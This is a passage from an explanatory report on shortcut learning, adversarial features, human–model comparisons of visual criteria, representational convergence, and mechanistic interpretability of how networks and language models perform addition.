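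Training on coloured digits follows a similar course. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to separate low digits from high ones when colour usually indicated the answer. The networks learned colour almost at once and came to rely mainly on the digit's shape only later. Adding random noise to the images preserved the reliance on colour, while using smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) reduced it. Li and colleagues offer a theory of why this happens, but it assumes that separate parts of the network already handle colour and shape.

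A shortcut can also displace other features that would have worked. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks of the same design on either clean pictures or pictures with a cue that gave away the class, such as a faint digit in the corner. They then replaced blocks of layers with ones trained on the other kind of picture to see which blocks lowered accuracy. Early layers lowered it mostly by encoding the cue, and later layers by losing features that would have been useful on clean pictures. No single block accounted for all of the lost accuracy.

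Most of these shortcuts are easy to state once someone finds them. For example, "it goes by the branch" is short and familiar, and a person could check it. Some other signals in training data are harder to describe.

### Patterns too faint for people

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a model get it wrong. This is easier when inputs have many dimensions. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph, for example, contains 3,072 numbers. If a feature is a weighted sum of them with weights of +1 and −1, changing each number by 0.01, up or down at random, typically moves the sum by about 0.55. If each change is instead chosen to increase the sum, it moves by 30.7.

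*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the patterns altered in such examples are often real evidence about the label, though many researchers had treated the examples as glitches. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label y, so that the average of y × feature is above zero. A useful feature is also robust if this average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each input. The ordinary loss does not distinguish useful features that are robust from those that are not.

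Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered until the network classified it as a cat, then labelled "cat". To any person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, against 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. At least by design, only the imperceptible alterations had linked the training pictures to their labels.

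The alterations may have added faint visible traces of a cat, and a critic whom Ilyas and colleagues cite found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this problem better. Each class had a fixed target, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled "cat", and what a person could see in the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Relying on those visible features would have hurt the network on ordinary photographs, yet it still got 43.7% right. In an opposite test, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small changes. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was also fairly resistant to such changes.

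A network can classify photographs of animals partly by patterns that no person has ever noticed, and doing so can make it more accurate. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had built adversarial examples that contain nothing a new network can learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges how useful the imperceptible features are, arguing that if they were as good as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

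Another objection, from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), is that many of these features respond to small patterns linked to features people recognise. For example, a fragment of fur texture might mean nothing by itself but still be part of something people can name. If the paper is right, some of the imperceptible features are closer to human ones, and easier to interpret, than they appear in isolation.

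### Traces of the camera

Some signals that people cannot perceive can still be described in ordinary terms. Examples are the traces that cameras and software leave in the pixels of a photograph. Earlier work had studied vision encoders, networks that turn images into representations for other programs to use, and found that a simple classifier could read details such as the camera model or the level of JPEG compression from these representations. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues asked why the encoders would preserve such information.

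The researchers argue that networks learn traces of camera and JPEG settings because these help to predict a photograph's content. People use longer lenses for football than for plots of land, and different apertures for weddings than for eyewear. The association can be weak: on a scale from 0 to 1, the link between JPEG settings and image class was 0.047 in one version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version encoded more of the traces, and the traces interfered more with their recognition of content. But the two versions differ in other ways too, so the researchers also controlled the association directly.

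Researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed a chosen share of the images with their class's setting and the rest with random settings. When all the settings were random, the JPEG setting could barely be read from the trained network's representations. It became easier to read as the association between class and setting grew stronger. Strong associations lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images recompressed in the same pattern as the training set. When every image had its class's setting, a plot of two classes' representations showed the classes almost completely mixed, with the points separated by compression instead.

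This is an extreme case that the researchers created. With ImageNet's natural associations, the same kind of network still grouped images mostly by content, and compression had only a slight effect. The traces can also be useful, since networks that were more sensitive to them were better at telling generated images from real photographs.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

A radiologist and a network given the same chest X-ray don't have the same information. The radiologist can usually consult the patient's history and view the image at full resolution. The network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had no history and received images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes some of the detail that matters for diagnosis. But it could use small, consistent differences in how hospitals produce their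 images, which people tend to overlook.

The researchers used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC (the ranking score used above for Haiku's line breaks) of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, the true value there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

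Much of the first result required no medical knowledge. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861. When scored on each hospital system separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network reached only 0.805 and 0.733.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency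 department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

Being able to identify the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used that information. To test whether it did, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

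| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from the same systems | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on patients from the hospitals they were trained on and, broadly, the worse they did on patients from Indiana. When the diagnosis was equally common at the training hospitals, the gap almost disappeared. An ordinary test on new patients from those hospitals would have given the best scores to the networks that relied most on which hospital a patient came from.

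The same pattern appeared in models built to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports that models which were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources did poorly on unfamiliar ones, and that they could pick up on differences between machines or in how patients were positioned. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports models that lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems. The researchers had expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer misleading cues, but models trained on one had the same problem.

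### Is the data at fault?

One reply is that a shortcut is a defect of the data and that learning worked as intended. The X-ray experiment supports this view. The hospital did predict pneumonia in the unbalanced data, so any method that made full use of those data would have used the hospital, and balancing the rates nearly closed the gap. D'Amour and colleagues accept that such cases exist, and cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the picture, so the most accurate possible model of those pictures would have to use the ink.

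The data can't be the whole explanation, because the training method also helps determine whether a model takes a shortcut available in the data. Networks trained on the same data in the same way can pick up different shortcuts when only their random seeds differ. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour without any change to the data. In the two-feature loan example, the model decides by the branch for 332 steps, even though the records contain everything needed to reject it.

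The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found predict the right class in ordinary test photographs as well as in the training set, so "defect" is also an awkward word for them. They count as wrong only because people want a classifier to ignore changes that people can't see. Zech and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so adding images from more hospitals wouldn't remove the cue. The network could do well in all of them and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

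Even where the data clearly cause the problem, people have to identify a cue before they can balance it in the data, which is hard if the cue is a scanner setting or a trace of compression. Some evidence suggests that people can reduce a model's reliance on cues they haven't identified. Stojnić and colleagues added a layer to existing encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG settings. The encoders also became less sensitive to other traces, with no loss in recognising content. Blurring images, recolouring them or removing their colour during training also helped, and these changes raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of the same objects from 26.4% to 30.0%.

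## How far do models' criteria differ from people's, and is the gap closing?

People and models can agree on ordinary cases while using different criteria. Researchers therefore build cases where two criteria would lead to different answers, or check whether people and models make mistakes on the same cases. They also compare which things people and models judge to be alike, and compare networks with brain recordings. These tests give conflicting results on whether the gap is closing.

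### A cat with an elephant's skin

A classifier that relies on fur and one that relies on outline will both label an ordinary photograph of a cat correctly. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues told such classifiers apart with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. The test has 1,280 pictures in 16 categories (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*). A model's shape bias is the number of pictures it labels by shape, divided by the number it labels by either shape or texture. If a model labels 20 of 100 pictures by shape, 60 by texture and 20 as something else, its shape bias is 25%.

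People mostly recognize objects by shape, but the image classifier ResNet-50 follows texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). Relying on texture can also cause errors on real photographs. Li and colleagues mention a hairless cat that a network may mistake for an elephant because of its skin.

The exact figures depend heavily on how researchers make and score the pictures. In some pictures, one of the two cues is barely visible, such as a keyboard's shape under an elephant's texture. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

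The score also ignores the many pictures that a model labels as neither the shape nor the texture. When networks trained on ImageNet could use all of its thousand labels, they named the shape in an average of 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%. When the scoring allowed only the test's own categories, the same networks averaged 20% for shape and 30% for texture, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%.

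Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shapes and textures in separate pictures. The score for each picture is 1 divided by the right label's rank among all of the model's labels, so second place earns 1/2. A model's texture preference is its texture score divided by the sum of its texture and shape scores. ResNet-50, the standard example of a texture-biased network, showed no bias on this test, with a preference of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the older one. Newer models leaned towards shape, including OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. The older test had found no clear preference in the OpenCLIP models.

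The new test doesn't quite replace the old one, because a model that recognises shapes and textures equally well separately may still follow the texture when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues validated the new test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected for models trained in various ways. They tested image encoders, not chatbots that accept pictures.

Researchers can deliberately change a network's preference for texture or shape through training. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks trained with help from text moved from texture towards shape on a dataset of small images. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a network that was trained on event-camera data, which consist largely of edges, and came close to people's pattern of choices. The paper cautions that a model's preference for shape when shape and texture conflict doesn't show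 that it relies strictly on shape elsewhere, a limit that applies to all tests of this kind.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Suppose a person and a model each label 100 pictures and each get 90 right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81 pictures and both wrong on one, so they would agree on 82. Suppose they actually agree on 86. Error consistency, also called kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve:

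kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

Here the person and the model share three of their ten mistakes, where chance would give one. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, also interpret kappa as a rate of copying. For two equally accurate judges, a kappa of 0.22 is what we would see if one copied 22% of the other's answers and gave the rest independently. A kappa of 1 means that they get exactly the same pictures wrong, though their wrong answers may differ. If the person calls a cat a dog and the model calls it a truck, they still count as agreeing.

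Unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be. A person who gets 90% right and a model that gets 60% right must disagree on at least 30 pictures in 100. Chance agreement is 58%, so kappa can't exceed (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29, even if the model fails on every picture that the person does.

The most widely used data come from a 2021 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which 52 networks and usually four to six people classified distorted photographs. Klein and colleagues recalculated the results with confidence intervals. People were still more consistent with one another than models were with people, by roughly 0.2. The model ranked most human-like was trained to match pictures with captions, but the intervals were too wide to distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking.

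Later kappa values don't clearly approach human consistency. *LAION-C* (2025) used new distortions and found kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 for models and people, which it describes as in line with the 2021 results. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) used monkeys' brain activity to compare them with networks. The average kappa was 0.13 between networks and monkeys, 0.22 between monkeys and 0.23 between networks. These numbers don't form a time series because the pictures and accuracies differ between studies.

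A model can become more accurate without its errors becoming more like people's. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025), networks generally read charts more accurately than people did but were more consistent with one another than with people.

### Which one is the odd one out?

Similarity judgements can show that people and models use different criteria even when neither makes a mistake. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. For a network, researchers find the two pictures it represents with the most similar vectors and count the third as its choice.

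In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used this task to study what drives the choices. They took 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 kinds of object and 20 million choices by VGG-16, an image classifier. From each set they extracted properties that predict the choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network. Raters judged the human properties to be mainly about meaning, such as whether something is food or technology. More of the network's properties were visual, such as round, green or stringy, or mixed the two, as in "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same pattern.

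Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to remove the difference. They started with a large vision model and fitted a linear transformation of its representations to human odd-one-out judgements. The transformed model matched people on 61.7% of new cases, close to the maximum of 66.7% possible given how often people disagree with each other. They used it to generate judgements for many more pictures, then trained other models to reproduce those judgements.

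To test the result, the researchers collected new human judgements of three kinds. The table shows how often models chose the same picture as most people. Random guessing would score 33%.

| What the judgement requires | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing very different things, such as a dog and a fish | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Telling apart things of one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
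| Spotting the one from another category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Models can score higher than the last column because the target is the majority's answer, and individual people often disagree with the majority. The largest gains came in comparisons between very different things. Before the change, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. The adjusted models also tended to be less certain on questions that people took longer to answer, a pattern the original models barely showed.

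Adjusting the models to match people more closely also improved their accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons in which they had to learn each category from a single labelled picture. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Google's multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better unadjusted vision models but did substantially worse than the adjusted ones.

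The first step also suggests that the original representation already contained much of the information people use, but that this information had too little influence on which pictures counted as similar. A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and combine directions in a representation, but it can't add information about the picture.

### The case for convergence

The gap would close without any such adjustment if models drifted towards human criteria as they improved. One reason to expect something like this is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever type of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if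 brains share this representation, whatever pushes models towards it should also make them more like brains.

The main evidence came from comparing vision models with language models on a collection of 1,024 photographs paired with captions. For each pair, one list contains the ten photographs most similar to its photograph in the vision model's representations, and another contains the ten captions most similar to its caption in the language model's. The score is the share of pairs that appear in both lists, averaged over the collection. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models scored higher. For DINOv2 and a language model called OpenLlama, the score is 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

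In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs, and the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the neighbour lists grew in proportion to the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable, so they conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that recent language models that did better on reasoning tests no longer matched DINOv2 more closely, although the old trend partly continued on simpler language tests.

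Model size can also inflate similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for many measures, two unrelated representations look more alike if they have more dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs between the two models and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. Measures of overall geometry then lost most of their upward trend, while agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained.

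Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that neither result settles the matter. When the number of neighbours is fixed, a larger collection tests agreement over shorter distances, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues saw. The correction by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. In one family of language models it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of each model alone. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to match vision models better. There is therefore good evidence that models broadly agree about neighbours, but whether their whole geometry converges is unresolved.

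### More accurate, less like us

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report the opposite trend. In each of three comparisons with people and monkeys, networks at first became more similar to primates as their accuracy improved, then less similar as it improved further.

In two of the comparisons, researchers recorded neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, and tried to predict the neurons' responses to a picture from the activity of a network's units. In the first, the networks that predicted best explained about half of the variation in the responses. They were around 70% accurate on ImageNet, and more accurate networks explained less. The second covered hundreds of publicly available networks, of which 111 classified pictures about as accurately as people and four did better.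 One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the responses no better than a network from 2019.

The third comparison was of the parts of a picture that matter for recognising an object. People highlighted the regions they considered most useful. For the networks, Linsley and colleagues used attribution maps, which score each pixel by how much a small change to it would affect the output. The best match was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

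This third result comes closest to comparing criteria, but both kinds of map are indirect evidence. A person may highlight an ear but recognise the animal by its outline, and an attribution map covers only the effects of small changes to one picture. When the researchers trained networks to match the human maps, the networks made more human-like decisions and predicted the neurons better. High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a human-like strategy, although ordinary training no longer seems to lead towards one.

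### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

The convergence studies mostly compare models with other models, whereas Linsley and colleagues compare models with primates. The two trends don't contradict each other, because networks could grow more alike while all becoming less like us.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared many vision networks with one another and with human brain scans. The dimensions that different networks shared were also the ones most similar to the brain, and keeping fewer than ten of these per network barely reduced the similarity. Similar representations don't guarantee similar criteria, however. A network could keep this shared core and still decide by something outside it, such as a watermark, because the decision also depends on how much weight later layers give each part of the representation.

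Agreement also depends on the level of detail. Vision and language models agree best about broad categories, and many unadjusted vision models were already close to people at spotting the picture from another category. They were much worse at judging how distant categories relate, such as whether a lizard is more like a fish or a fruit. *MAME* finds that people and networks align on high-level features of pictures but not on low-level processing. A model can therefore become more human-like at one level without doing so at another.

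### Unequal tests

Some of the measured gap comes from testing people and models under different conditions. People's accuracies in the 2021 experiment were closer to one another's than to the models', so the kappas between people would tend to be higher even if people and models used the same criterion. Time also affects the comparison. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Ollikka and colleagues (2024) in which people were better than networks at recognising objects in unusual poses, but only if the people had enough time.

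Test conditions can also hide differences. Suppose a network's first choice for a picture of a cat is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If the test allows only 16 categories and "rabbit" isn't one of them, the researchers record the answer as "cat" and count it as correct. The odd-one-out task has a different problem, because only the people are actually asked a question. Researchers choose how to derive the network's answer from its representation, and the linear transformation used by Muttenthaler and colleagues shows how much that choice can change the result.

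Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each person or model, at an accuracy of around 75%, to make kappa more reliable. Matching what people and models know and can perceive is harder. For example, a network may detect faint pixel patterns that a radiologist can't see, while the radiologist may know the patient's history.

How much this objection matters depends on the claim. If a network fails where people succeed, the reason may be unequal conditions, in which case the failure doesn't show that the network lacks an ability. But a hospital that runs a network on shrunken X-rays relies on whatever criterion the network applies to them, even if a radiologist would do no better with the same images.

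## What does a learned procedure look like once it is recovered?

So far, this report has compared only the answers, mistakes and similarity judgements of people and models. Addition allows a closer comparison, because schools teach the human method step by step and researchers have traced how several networks add. In small networks trained only to add, they have recovered most of the procedure, and it is quite different from the one schools teach.

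### Adding with angles

The small networks learn addition modulo n, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by n. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. A person would add 7 and 8, then subtract 12.

The networks turn each number into an angle. With n = 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. The two angles add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

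A network's representation can hold an angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Two formulas from school trigonometry then add the angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

The point for 7 is (−0.87, −0.5) and the point for 8 is (−0.5, −0.87). The formulas give (0, 1), the point at 90 degrees.

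The last step scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the angle grows. It is also a weighted sum of the two coordinates just computed, so a network can calculate it in its last layer and then output the answer with the highest score.

With only one circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high. Here 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87, so the lead is only 0.13. The networks therefore use several circles at once, each with its own frequency k. At frequency 5, for example, each step is five times as large, or 150 degrees. The full score is

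score(c) = sum over frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

where 2π is a full turn. For 7 + 8 with n = 12, the frequencies 1 and 5 give these scores:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The second frequency raises the lead to 1 by placing 2 and 4 almost opposite 3 on its circle, which leaves 1 and 5 as the closest rivals.

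### Finding the procedure in the weights

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this procedure in a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models. The network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its inputs were arbitrary labels, so they didn't indicate that 8 comes after 7, let alone that numbers could lie on a circle.

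The researchers looked for sines and cosines throughout the network. They found only six frequencies noticeably present in the table that turns each label into a representation, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The last step used ten directions in the output of the preceding units, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

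The researchers then removed the five frequencies, which reduced the network's performance to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency. This formula captured 95% of the variation in the scores. Using it lowered the loss on pairs not used in training from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which suggests that the remaining variation was making the network slightly worse.

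Early in training, the network memorised the some 3,800 sums it was trained on, so it got all of those right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and how badly without them. Both measures showed the frequency-based procedure forming gradually before the jump, which came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, says that researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely for grokking.

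The same network therefore got the same training pairs right using first one criterion and then another. Stating the first would take a list of thousands of sums, while stating the second takes one line plus five frequencies and their weights.

That line does well on the four tests for a useful statement. It agrees with the network's decisions, it is short, and its terms are familiar to anyone who remembers some trigonometry. A person could predict the network's answers by adding, but the formula also predicts which wrong answers come closest. If the five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away in either direction, would score about 2.6. The numbers right next to the correct answer would score about −2, lower than most others. The network would therefore be unlikely to miss by one, which is an easy mistake for a person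 to make.

The network's criterion is unlike ours, but we can still state it precisely in mathematics. Although everyday language has no short phrase for "the number at which five waves peak together", a reader who knows what a cosine is can follow every step and work out what the network would do.

### Clocks and pizzas

The scoring formula doesn't specify how the network combines the two angles. Nanda and colleagues proposed that it multiplies sines and cosines as in the trigonometric formulas above, a method later nicknamed the "clock". In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained with other settings use a different method, called the "pizza", and that one network can contain both.

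A pizza network averages the two points on the circle. The average of 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, half of their 450-degree total. The average of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees, so later layers have to treat opposite directions as the same answer. The average also lies closer to the centre if the two numbers are far apart on the circle. It is 0.97 from the centre for 7 and 8 but only 0.26 for 5 and 10, so the network gets a weaker signal for 5 + 10 even though the right answer is the same.

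In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are related procedures, because both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. If training could produce unrelated procedures even for a task this simple, we would learn little about one network by recovering another's procedure. The theorem is about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

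In the networks, each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way. In the table above, frequency 1 gives high scores to 2, 3 and 4, while frequency 5 gives them to 3, 8 and 10, so only 3 scores high on both. The theorem holds only approximately here, because a frequency gives some answers higher scores than others without ruling any out completely. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score well above the rest grows only with the logarithm of n. When they trained clock, pizza and simpler networks on a wide range of n, the number of frequencies grew at about that rate.

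In a second paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, largely the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. They downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock and found that its first layer of units worked from the sum of the two points, as in a pizza. Its units were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to be the distinguishing feature of a pizza. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their points, did something different and kept both points intact.

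Whether these variants count as one procedure depends on how detailed a description has to be. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programmers' versions of the same search algorithm. All of the variants end in the same kind of score, so the one-line formula holds either way, but the dispute does affect claims about the steps that lead up to it and about which pairs of numbers give a network a weak signal.

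### Numbers on a helix

Waves also turn up in language models, which learn to add as a by-product of predicting text and add ordinary numbers that don't wrap around. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, gave GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, extra training on sums until it got 99.74% of new ones right. In its middle layers, the model's best guess was often within 10 of the answer but rarely exact. When it added 15 and 93, some later parts of the model raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of every even number or every number ending in 8.

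The waves came from the model's earlier training on text. When the same network was trained only on sums, starting from random weights, it used only the long waves that give a number's approximate size, and it was less accurate. When the researchers started it with the number representations of a model trained on text, it reached perfect accuracy on new sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe these representations more exactly in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They found that nine quantities capture most of the information about a number that these models use when adding. One is the number itself, and the other eight are the cosine and sine of its position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A circle combined with a straight line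 makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

An example is 36 + 59. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, each step is 3.6 degrees, so the sum lies at 342 degrees, the position of 95, but 94 and 96 are very close by. As with the small networks, the faster circles help separate the neighbours.

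To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its representation of the first number with the helix for another number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer to the new sum by an average of 7.2 points. Transplanting the other number's whole representation raised the score by 8.3 points, and transplanting the best nine-number statistical summary of that representation raised it by 6.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

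In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle step uses the trigonometric formulas, but they couldn't isolate it, and they point out that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the representations must contain something the helix leaves out.

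### A bag of rules

Nikankin and colleagues gave a rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They argue that language models add by using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. Many units each apply a crude rule that raises the scores of some answers, such as those in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits, and the right answer ends up with the highest score. The rules can be messy. One unit, which the researchers classify as favouring results from 4 to 6, raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05" the most, but also raises those of 948 and 891.

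Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The calculation follows two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for the approximate size of each number leading to a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", and then to "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to "the sum ends in 5". Haiku answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

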